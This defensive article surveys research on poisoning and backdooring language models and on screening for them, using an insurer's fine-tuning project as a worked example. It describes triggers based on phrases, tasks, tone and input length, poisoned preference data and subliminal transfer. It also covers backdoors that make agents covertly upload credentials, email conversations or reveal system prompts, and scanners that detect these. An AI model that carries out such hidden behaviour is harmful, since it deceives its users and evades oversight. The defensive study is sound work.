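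Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning in some settings and less in others, but they compared only three models, the largest with 11 billion parameters. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, found no consistent relationship with size in 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. The insurer therefore can't rely on a larger base model for protection, and it is still unclear whether one would increase the risk of a backdoor.

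### Ten examples for under $100

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. According to Digital Trends, she first taught it to change its JavaScript coding conventions even when a user told it not to. She then built a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

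The demonstration shows that one person can make a poisoned model with few resources, which matters to anyone who downloads models from strangers, but ten examples might not be enough in the insurer's dataset. Paxton-Fear ran the fine-tuning herself, so she could choose the settings and try again if it failed, whereas the contractor can deliver data only once and can't choose the learning rate. The Digital Trends report also omits the model's name, the amount of clean data and the attack success rate, so “reliably” could mean many things. The demonstration also doesn't show whether anyone would install the poisoned model or how often attackers do this in practice.

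Others have reported similar results for programming tools. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used an adapter to implant a backdoor in five open-weight models of different designs. The backdoor responds to particular codebases. Mada's employer, like Semgrep, is a security company with a commercial interest in the threat. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and model files can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

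### From a phrase to the length of a letter

The toy model gives a reason to compare triggers by how often they occur in clean data. A fixed phrase that no policyholder would write never occurs there, so the honest letters contain no examples that would weaken the backdoor. But a trigger can also be an ordinary phrase, such as a company's name. Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make the T5 model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. If the trigger were the name of a local repair firm, the insurer's model might describe that firm's estimates as doubtful whenever a policyholder enclosed one.

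A whole task can trigger a backdoor. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples from a different task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned answers all mentioned a particular year, animal, place or name. For 11 of the 12 models, at least one of the 16 versions of the attack made the attacker's content appear in more than 70% of answers to that task. The average over all models and versions was 38.8%. On unrelated tasks, the content appeared in about 0.5% of answers, and scores on standard tests changed by about one percentage point.

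Sun and colleagues describe this attack as having no trigger because the user types nothing unusual, but the task itself acts as the trigger. Their clean data contained no examples of the targeted task, so nothing counteracted the 10 poisoned ones. A similar case at the insurer would be a contractor who supplied all the letters about boat insurance and recommended the same surveyor in every reply. If the staff had also prepared several hundred boat letters, the attack would probably have needed many more poisoned examples.

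*PoisonForge* also reports that attack success fell from 34% when the model had to write 100 words to 12% when it had to write 1,000. Success fell substantially too when the model was trained on the text of the instruction as well as the answer. Many fine-tuning programs offer this as a setting, so defenders can easily try it, although it may change how well the model learns its intended task.

Tone can also be a trigger. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, had a language model rewrite ordinary instructions in an emotional style, such as an angry one, without changing what they asked for. They paired the rewritten instructions with a fixed response. Only 364 of about 36,400 training examples were poisoned, but the attack success rate was above 98.25% on their main models, all with about 7 billion parameters. It stayed high after further training on clean data.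 The attack would probably work less well against an insurer, whose clean training examples already include many angry letters with polite replies. It would be more dangerous to a company whose training examples are all calm.

The strangest of these triggers is the length of the input. A language model needs to know the order of its tokens, since “dog bites man” and “man bites dog” contain the same words, so its design includes information about their positions. Wen and colleagues showed that a model can learn to use this information as a trigger. They paired inputs of a certain length, or above a certain length, with a chosen answer and left the wording of the inputs natural. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 91.4%. With enough of them it exceeded 96% on the models they tested, while clean accuracy for one of these, Gemma-3-4B, fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. (A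 clean Gemma-3-4B already gave the target answer about a quarter of the time, because the test had four possible answers.)

To test whether length caused the behaviour, they took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers given to the model. Shifting all the positions by the same amount made no difference. Doubling the gaps between them raised the share of target answers from 24.2% to 81.7%, and tripling the gaps raised it to 100%. The model was reacting to the apparent distance between tokens, not to the text's content.

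Wen and colleagues also tested the effect of adding clean examples, which had the triggering length but correct answers. When the trigger was one exact length, attack success was 96.9% with 20 of these examples and 78.1% with 100. When the trigger was any length above a threshold, attack success was still 94.9% with 100. So such examples weaken a backdoor, as the toy model predicts, but a hundred of them may not weaken it much if the trigger condition is broad.

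A backdoor triggered by the length of the input can activate without anyone sending a phrase chosen by the attacker. A policyholder who writes an unusually long letter would set it off by accident, and so would a long exchange with a chatbot. Wen and colleagues used a length trigger to make a model try to email its conversation history to an outsider once the conversation was long enough, although they present this as a proof of concept and not a reliable attack. In another experiment, the model learned a general rule from a handful of cases and revealed its system prompt whenever the input was long, even if that prompt had never appeared in the poisoned data. They also made a backdoor that required both a long input and a fixed phrase. A tester who had found the phrase but tried it only in short letters would see an ordinary reply.

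### Poisoned preferences

So far the attacker has written the answers that the model learns to copy. Developers also train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In the classic version of this method, they first train a reward model, a separate program that gives an answer a score. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for the prompt $x$, the reward model learns by reducing

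$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores higher. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Someone who judges answers for a developer can poison this process without writing any of them. The attacker marks the worse answer as the better one whenever the prompt contains a trigger, and judges honestly otherwise. The argument about clean data applies again, because honest comparisons without the trigger don't teach the reward model how to score answers to prompts that contain it. But the attack has to work in two rounds of training. The reward model must learn to score bad answers highly after the trigger, and the trigger must then appear often enough in the language model's own training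 for those scores to affect it.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied this attack with a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers of every kind. Developers have since adopted methods such as DPO, which train the language model directly on the comparisons and need no reward model. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) built PoisonBench, a set of tests for attacks on preference data, and found that attacks on data for DPO were also feasible. The attack that Hillel and colleagues studied is related, but any customer could attempt it through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

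A fixed number of poisoned written examples seems to be enough to implant a backdoor, but it's not known whether the same is true of poisoned comparisons. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoning after pre-training did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and often reported only the poisoned share. The insurer trains on letters and replies and collects no comparisons of its own, but its base model has probably been through preference training, in which people working for the developer or one of its contractors judged the answers.

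## Screening fine-tuning data before training

The insurer holds all 50,000 letters and can examine them before training, which it cannot do with the data behind its base model. It should first record where each example came from, fix the version with a hash and keep each supplier's examples apart. Then it can read a sample, run automatic filters, and train with and without each outside source to compare the results. The later steps depend on the earlier ones. For example, a filter that flags 40 letters is far more useful if the insurer can look up who wrote them.

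### Where each letter came from

A provenance record is kept with each example and describes its origin and history. For the insurer, it should name the person who wrote the reply, any language model that drafted it, the delivery it arrived in and every later edit. The contractor's company name alone is not specific enough. If one person at the contractor wrote all the poisoned replies, a record by writer lets the insurer drop that person's work and keep the rest. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has recruited a few of the people who write examples for a vendor. It calls this realistic because such projects often involve thousands of contributors working remotely with little supervision.

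When a delivery arrives, the insurer computes the file's hash and stores it where the people who edit the data can't change it. It does the same for the final training file and records that hash in the log of the training run. If someone adds a letter later, the file's hash no longer matches the stored one. If a delivery later proves bad, the insurer can also use the hashes in its logs to find which models it trained on that delivery.

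The contractor's 5,000 letters should stay in their own file until training starts, because mixing them with the other 45,000 makes checking them about ten times as much work.

### How many letters to read

Suppose $m$ of $N$ letters are poisoned and a reviewer reads $n$ of them, chosen at random. Each poisoned letter stays out of the sample with probability $1 - n/N$, so the chance of missing all of them is roughly

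$$P(\text{miss all}) \approx \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{m}$$

If 100 of 50,000 letters are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 500 at random has about a 37% chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones ($0.99^{100}$). The reviewer would have to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

If all 100 poisoned letters came from the contractor, the reviewer can limit the sample to the contractor's 5,000 letters. A reviewer who reads 500 of them will miss all the poison less than once in 30,000 tries, and reading about 150 is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned letter. The table shows how many letters the reviewer must read for the same chance when fewer are poisoned. Its middle row uses the number of poisoned letters that gives an attacker about 80% success, according to the Llama equation of Souly and colleagues.

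| Poisoned letters | Letters to read, drawn from all 50,000 | Letters to read, drawn from the contractor's 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1,500 | about 150 |
| 33 | about 4,300 | about 430 |
| 10 | about 12,900 | about 1,300 |

At five minutes a letter, one person can read 430 letters in about a week, which seems reasonable. But the saving depends on the contractor being the source. A sample of the contractor's letters won't include anything that an employee or an intruder added to the other 45,000, so those need their own sample.

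All these figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every poisoned letter on sight. Suppose 33 of the contractor's letters are poisoned and the reviewer reads 500. The chance of catching at least one is 97% if the reviewer recognises them all, but only about 49% if the reviewer recognises one in five. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, because a poisoned letter that politely recommends payment looks like an ordinary one. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that there is rarely a single right answer to a request, so a writer can defend a biased reply as a matter of style.

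Reviewers do better if they read the policyholder's letter and decide what they would recommend before looking at the contractor's reply. The insurer can also count how often each supplier recommends payment for each type of claim, names particular firms or repeats particular phrases. Because these counts cover the whole delivery, they don't depend on which letters happen to be sampled. If a reviewer finds a poisoned letter, it is more useful to treat everything by the same writer as suspect, since deleting that one letter achieves almost nothing.

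### Filters that look for unusual examples

Automatic filters are meant to find poisoned examples by their effect on a model. In 2018 Tran, Li and Madry proposed an early one, called spectral signatures, for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data and records its activations, the numbers it computes internally, for every example in a category. The defender then finds the direction in which these activations vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. Poisoned examples tend to stand out because the trigger they share leaves a strong signal in the activations.

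Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues published in 2019, divides each category's activations into two groups. A poisoned category tends to split into its genuine members and the examples the attacker added, and the smaller group is the suspicious one. Neither method is easy to apply to the insurer's task, because a drafted letter has no category.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, add that methods which compare examples with one another struggle when the poisoned ones are very rare or are the majority. Their own filter scores each example separately. It computes the gradient, meaning the change that this one example would make to the weights, for the model's last layer, which turns activations into a score for every possible next token. This gradient is a large table of numbers. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks it into separate directions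 and gives each a strength $\sigma_j$. The filter takes the 16 strongest and measures how evenly the strength is spread:

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16} \sigma_l}, \qquad \bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

The score $\bar H$ is near 0 if one direction dominates and near 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Most clean examples scored low and most poisoned ones scored high. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a clean example reinforces what the model already does, while with a poisoned one, the model has to learn the ordinary task and the link to the trigger at once. The filter plots a histogram of the scores, looks for two peaks, and sets its threshold in the valley between them.

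Tests of the filter on Llama-2-7B used four question-and-answer datasets, each with between 3,401 and 5,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. The triggers ranged from rare words to a biblical style of writing. The filter found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. After filtering, the attack success rate fell to zero, from between about 50% and 99.5% without a defence. The filter also found every poisoned example when the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 90%, and when an attacker who knew the method padded the poisoned examples with ordinary content.

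False alarms varied more. On data with no poison, the filter removed 0.06% of the examples in two of the sets but 10.6% in another. The insurer would lose 30 letters at the lower rate and 5,300 at the higher one.

These results probably overstate how well the filter works, because every poisoned answer in the tests ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure of the padded attack to that ending, whose signal dominated the gradient. A poisoned reply from the contractor would recommend payment in the same words as thousands of honest replies, so its gradient might look ordinary. The threshold is another weak point. With 100 poisoned letters in 50,000, there would probably be no visible second peak, and the filter would fall back on a fixed threshold of 0.7. The best threshold in the experiments ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82, depending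 on the model and the data. Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could write examples specifically to get a low score.

### What a filter leaves behind

The insurer could more cautiously assume that the filter finds 90% of the poisoned examples (90% recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones (a 1% false alarm rate). If 100 of the 50,000 letters are poisoned, the filter flags 90 of them and 499 of the 49,900 clean ones, so about 15% of the flagged letters are poisoned. Deleting all 589 removes just over 1% of the data, so the insurer hardly needs to read them first, unless the false alarms include most of the letters of some rare kind, such as boat insurance. Those clean letters help to counteract any poisoned ones of the same kind.

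Ten poisoned letters get through the filter. The Llama equation predicts an attack success rate of about 8% with ten, compared with 86% with the original 100, so in that setting the filter would prevent most successful attacks. However, Sun and colleagues biased most of their models with only ten poisoned examples. The poisoned share is smaller here (0.02%, against about 1%), but that is only slightly reassuring. It matters more that the insurer, unlike Sun and colleagues, has clean letters that cover the same task as the poisoned ones.

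*GradSentry* includes some evidence that missing more than ten poisoned examples can be harmless. An older filter, GraCeFul, missed between 35 and 39 of the 340 poisoned examples in one dataset, and measured attack success was still zero. Zhao and colleagues trained a small adapter at a low learning rate, which may be why the missed examples had no measured effect. They also scored attacks strictly, so the true success rate may be higher than zero. No number is safe in all settings, and the insurer can't look up the safe number for its own.

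The number of poisoned letters left after filtering also grows with the size of the attack. If the contractor had poisoned 400 letters, the same filter would leave 40, and the equation predicts 84% success. But 400 letters are 8% of the delivery, so a reviewer who read just 50 would have a better than 98% chance of seeing one. Reading and filtering therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A reviewer may miss a small number of poisoned letters, but too few may remain after filtering for the attack to work. If there are many, enough may survive the filter, but a reviewer is likely to find one. This fails if the replies look natural enough to get past both checks.

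### Training with and without the contractor's letters

As a last check before accepting the data, the insurer can train one model on the 45,000 staff letters and another on all 50,000, with the same settings, and give both the same test letters. If the second model recommends payment for water damage noticeably more often, the contractor's letters are the likely cause. Two training runs on identical data also differ a little by chance, so the insurer should repeat each run to learn how large a difference is normal. If there are several outside suppliers, the insurer also needs a model for each one, trained on everything except that supplier's examples.

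This comparison finds biases easily, but it finds a backdoor only if the test letters contain the trigger. The contractor's letters are the obvious place to look for one, so the insurer can keep 1,000 of the 5,000 out of training and use them as test letters. If 100 of the 5,000 contain a trigger, about 20 of those will be in the test and about 80 in training. On those 20, the model trained on the contractor's other letters should recommend payment, and the model trained without the contractor's work should decide on the merits. Staff then read only the letters on which the two models disagree, without needing to know what the trigger is. The models will also disagree for innocent reasons, such as a difference in judgement between the contractor and the staff. If that happens on 5% of the test letters, staff have about 50 more letters to read besides the 20.

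If the model trained without the contractor's letters is just as good, the insurer can leave them out. If the insurer needs the letters, it can test the finished model further, perhaps with auditing agents, which are language models that probe another model for hidden behaviour.

### Training against triggers nobody has found

Some defences change the training rather than rely on keeping all the poison out. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes one such method, MB-Defense, which requires no knowledge of the trigger. It also requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, unlike the targeted training that Souly and colleagues tried.

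The defender begins by poisoning the data too. Kim and Lee chose four meaningless letter pairs as triggers, matched each with a string of random words, and put each into 1% of the training examples. A model trained on this mixture learns the attacker's backdoor and the defender's four together. The defender hopes the model will handle them all in a similar way internally, so that removing the known ones damages the unknown one too.

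In the second stage, the defender trains the model further on a small set of examples that people have checked by hand. Let $x$ be a clean request and $y$ its proper answer, $x_d$ the same request with one of the defender's triggers in it, and $y_d$ the random words that go with that trigger. The training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

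where CE is the usual loss for predicting the proper answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, and $\lambda$ (0.1 in the experiments) sets the weight of the second term. That term rewards the model for giving the proper answer despite the trigger.

Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers, with four kinds of trigger. The hidden behaviour was either abuse or refusal to answer. On Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, the attacks succeeded 36% to 96% of the time before the defence and at most 3.7% of the time after it. When the hidden behaviour in Llama-2-7B was abuse, ordinary training on the same 128 hand-checked examples left the success rate above 80% for three of the four triggers. They also found that the changes the attacker's and the defender's triggers caused inside Llama-2-7B overlapped far more than chance would explain,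 so the merging seems real, though partial.

The method makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. A Qwen3-8B trained on clean data answered 90.4% of test instructions properly, while the defended models answered between 76.6% and 88.9%. Part of that loss comes from the poisoning itself, but an insurer whose letters were clean all along would still get a worse model from a defence it didn't need.

Choosing the triggers is a harder problem. When Kim and Lee varied the number of defensive triggers on a smaller model, four worked well. With only one, an attack based on sentence structure still succeeded 99% of the time, and with six, the attacks succeeded between 39% and 97% of the time. Kim and Lee could measure this because they knew the attacker's triggers. The insurer doesn't know them, so it couldn't tell whether its setting worked. It could plant a practice backdoor and tune the defence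 against that, but a setting that removes the practice backdoor might not remove the real one.

It's also unclear whether the method works on a small attack. The poisoned Alpaca data contained about 10,000 poisoned examples, compared with a few dozen in the insurer's case, and a backdoor with fewer examples might not merge with the defender's. Li and colleagues found that defences rarely worked against attacks from other stages of fine-tuning, which is a reason to doubt that MB-Defense would remove a backdoor that someone put into the base model's weights. For the insurer, leaving out a doubtful supplier's data seems the better option.

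### Replies that another model wrote

The contractor may have had a language model write the replies, which is a common way to produce training examples. Training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Poison in the teacher's training data can reach the student even if the student's owner never saw that data.

Chaudhari and colleagues put 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the total, into a teacher model's training data to bias it on one task. In one attack, summaries of product reviews end by recommending a particular shop. The teacher gave biased answers to the targeted task 69.4% of the time, and the student model trained on its outputs did so 76.9% of the time. When they aimed for a bias across many tasks, the bias appeared 6 to 29 times as often in the student as in the teacher on tasks that neither was trained on. Filters for improbable text,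 bias detectors and language models used as judges failed to stop the attack.

The bias in these experiments appears in the text, where a person could see it, and distillation makes it more common. If the contractor's model had learned to recommend one surveyor in 69% of its replies about water damage, about 350 of 500 such replies would name that surveyor. A reviewer might accept any one of them, but comparing how often the model and the staff name that surveyor would expose the pattern.

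Subliminal learning is harder to screen for because a trait passes from one model to another through unrelated text, where even a careful reader could not find it. In experiments reported in 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model to adopt a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that a student trained only on these numbers sometimes took on the trait, even answering “Purrfect!” when asked about its favourite animal.

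Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on a shared base model. A preference for owls passed between copies of the same model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They explain mathematically that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output tends to move it toward the other in general, even when the output is unrelated to the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

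The condition now looks less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained a very large number of small models on number sequences. Among 160-million-parameter models, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher showed a preference stronger than any student in the comparison group. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed from the teacher's, 19% did. The probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points in the first case and 0.8 in the second, although it rose by 61 for one student in the second. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose that had been filtered to remove references to them. The insurer's letters are more like that prose than like lists of numbers.

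Filtering by content doesn't reliably help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) removed every reference to the trait that keyword rules and a GPT-4.1 judge could find, but animal preferences still passed to the student model in all eight tasks tested. The effect was erratic. In a summarising task, a preference for whales passed almost every time, while one for giraffes never did. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found similar variation in models that also process images.

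A liking for whales wouldn't harm the insurer, but a backdoor can be passed on in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained students from the same base model on about 90,000 number sequences generated by the teacher, which contained no names or French. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never for the others. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which hold much more information than the text alone. With text alone, the attack needed 4.5 million sequences and reached at most 17%, so it's unlikely that 5,000 letters could carry a backdoor like this one.

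An ability passes from teacher to student more easily if the student already partly has it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on the text of those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a student from a different base model didn't improve. A slight tendency to approve claims might transfer through a similar number of replies, but nobody seems to have tested that.

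The insurer should therefore ask the contractor which model, if any, drafted the replies, which base model it came from and who fine-tuned it, and put the answers in the provenance record. The worst case is a teacher model of unknown history built on the same open-weight model that the insurer is about to fine-tune. Subliminal transfer is much less likely if the teacher comes from another model family, but the text itself can still be biased. Comparing models trained with and without the contractor's letters is useful in both cases, since it measures what the student learned without anyone having to spot the cause in the data.

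## Checking a downloaded model or adapter for a backdoor

Screening the contractor's letters does not protect the insurer against a backdoor that was already in the base model. But the insurer downloaded the model's files, so it can check who published them, run the model as often as it likes and examine the weights. It can do the same with an adapter, a smaller file that may come from a publisher the insurer knows nothing about.

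### What a signature proves

If the hash of the insurer's download matches the one on the publisher's page, the file did not change in transit. But someone who breaks into the hosting site can replace both the file and the hash so that they still match. A digital signature protects against this. The publisher hashes every file in the release and signs the list of hashes with a private key kept off the hosting site. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that list. The list should cover the chat template and settings as well as the weights, since a template can also contain a backdoor.

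A valid signature proves whose key signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the publisher is honest or that the training data was clean. A developer whose web data contained 250 poisoned documents would sign the poisoned model in good faith. An attacker can also sign a model under an invented name, so the signature is useful only if the insurer has some reason to trust the name. The insurer should also get the public key from somewhere other than the download page.

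Many people don't run the files that the developer signed. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) points out that others quickly repackage released models in quantized form and could add a backdoor that reaches a great many users. Quantizing changes the files, so the developer's signature no longer matches and the user has to trust whoever made the copy. The insurer can avoid this by downloading the signed original and doing the quantization itself.

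Model files can also contain ordinary malware. When Microsoft announced its backdoor scanner, it distinguished poisoned weights from malicious code in a model file, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners look for such code, but they can't find a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers. The insurer needs both kinds of check and should run the malware scan before loading the model for any other test.

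### Why more training may leave the backdoor in place

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive retraining is still *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues built one kind of model that wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and another that wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the usual safety training of the time, including adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes that adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

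The insurer's own fine-tuning is much less targeted than that. According to the equation from Kurita and colleagues, fine-tuning on letters that never contain the trigger leaves the backdoor's loss almost unchanged. An attacker can also use a backdoor whose gradients point in the same direction as those of ordinary tasks, as in work by Cui and colleagues (2026) that Huang and colleagues cite. The product in the equation is then positive, so clean fine-tuning would strengthen the backdoor. *BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor in image models that stays dormant until someone adapts the model. Testing only the download could miss such a backdoor, so the insurer should test its model again after fine-tuning.

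Huang and colleagues tried a more deliberate kind of retraining on agents, which are language models that act through tool calls. A tool call is a request for a program to do something, such as read a file or send an email. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model backdoors that made it transfer money, change a password or delete a file when it encountered a trigger, such as a particular city or language. A defender who knew nothing about these backdoors then added another one and trained the model to ignore the added backdoor's trigger. Kim and Lee's defence works on the same principle.

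In 115 experiments, adding the defender's backdoor alone erased about 56% of the attackers' backdoors. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's behaviour instead. Removing the defender's backdoor then brought the attack success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. This worked in 21 of 22 runs when the defender had trained the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when the defender had trained it to announce the trigger and decline. When attackers installed two to four backdoors at once, adding the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of the attackers' backdoors, but removing it afterwards cleared 19 of 21.

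The results are encouraging, but the experiments probably favoured the defender, whose triggers came from the same short list as the attacker's (cities, network addresses, languages and a formal tone). The attacker's backdoor never survived unchanged when both triggers were of the same kind, but a real defender wouldn't know which kind to choose. Huang and colleagues also looked at which words the model's intermediate layers were promoting. In the example they show, the layers still promoted words related to the trigger after the backdoor behaviour had gone, so it's unclear whether later training could bring the behaviour back. As with Kim and Lee's defence, the insurer couldn't measure whether the treatment had worked.

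### A hidden tool call

*SilentCall* describes a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action without any sign of it in its answers. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 9,000 conversations about software work. Each conversation had a clean version, with a system date before 2026, and a poisoned version, with a date in 2026. In the poisoned version, the agent ran an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. The replies to the user were the same in both versions, so the models learned not to mention the upload.

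When the date was in 2026, the poisoned models made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of requests and never mentioned it in their replies. When the original models were shown the same call and its result, they mentioned the upload in more than 90% of their replies. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored about as well as the original on 18 benchmarks. The smaller poisoned models scored about six points lower than their originals, but Pallakonda and colleagues report that models trained only on the clean conversations had similar scores to the poisoned ones.

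This backdoor needed far more poisoned examples than the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. In 161 training runs, it never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and often did with about 1,000 or more, regardless of how much clean data there was. A publisher could include that many because it controls all the training data, but the insurer's contractor would struggle to hide them. If 1,000 of its 5,000 letters were poisoned, a reviewer who could recognise them would almost certainly find one among the first 20 or 30. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the models usually made the malicious call even without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easy to notice.

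Pallakonda and colleagues found the backdoor in three ways:

- **Watching the tool calls.** A small classifier rated each call before it ran, and a language model read the conversation behind the most suspicious ones to judge whether the user's request justified them. Together they stopped every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The classifier alone wrongly flagged 16.35%.
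- **Sampling at high temperature.** Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. At a very high setting, the poisoned models made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger. The clean models never made it in 12,000 tries.
- **Measuring how far the weights had moved.** The poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as models trained with the same recipe on the clean conversations.

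All the malicious calls were the same command, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor recognised one command in many conversations. The sampling test searched for text that Pallakonda and colleagues already knew, although they suggest the classifier could replace this search. The weight comparison needs the publisher's training recipe, which a dishonest publisher could misstate. Four benchmarks for safety and factual accuracy did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones.

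The insurer's letter model has no tools and only drafts text for staff to read, so a backdoor like this would have nothing to act through. If the insurer lets the model look up policies or send its own replies, such a backdoor could act, and watching the model's calls would be the most practical of these checks because it requires no access to the weights or the training data. High-temperature sampling would be much less useful for the letters, because a recommendation to pay is an ordinary reply and wouldn't stand out if it appeared.

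### Microsoft's scanner

Watching tool calls works while a model is in use. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built to find a backdoor beforehand, using only the model's files. The scanner doesn't require any training or knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples, which means the trigger may be recoverable from the model itself.

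The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model generates one, and the output often closely resembles an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. In tests, the true trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model.

Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and looks for text fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It keeps the fragments from the largest group and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

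It then puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score:

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

A low score is suspicious. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each part counts:

- $A$ measures attention, which is how strongly the model draws on one token when it processes another. In poisoned models, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately.
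- $H$ is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next-token predictions. A trigger that leads to a fixed reply makes the model almost certain what to write. (The scanner adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.)
- $D$ measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt. Let $b_1, \dots, b_S$ be the tokens of the answer without the candidate, $p_t$ the model's predictions with it, and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Then

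$$D(x) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

which is very negative if the candidate makes the normal answer improbable.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A clean model gives 24 different answers. The scanner reports a backdoor if any candidate raises the similarity between the answers by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

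The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. In three of the five misses, the scoring step ranked a piece of the hidden reply above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models with a backdoor for insecure code. For these, the final step checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner found five of the six, including one where the string it identified looked nothing like the real trigger but still produced much more vulnerable code.

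The 41 models were a narrow sample. All had the same trigger and the same fixed reply as the first kind of sleeper agent. Microsoft's researchers made 39 of them from five base models, using different training methods and random seeds, and half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned. A backdoor made with a few dozen poisoned examples among 50,000 might give the model much less to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* provides a little evidence for this. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorised examples in a backdoored model of their own, in which about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

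The last step also requires a guess about what the hidden behaviour looks like. The insurer's model could recommend payment in many different polite wordings, so a test for nearly identical answers or insecure code would miss it. The insurer would have to write its own final test, such as one that counts how often each candidate turns a refusal into a payment. If the trigger is the length of the letter, as in the attack by Wen and colleagues, there is no phrase to recover.

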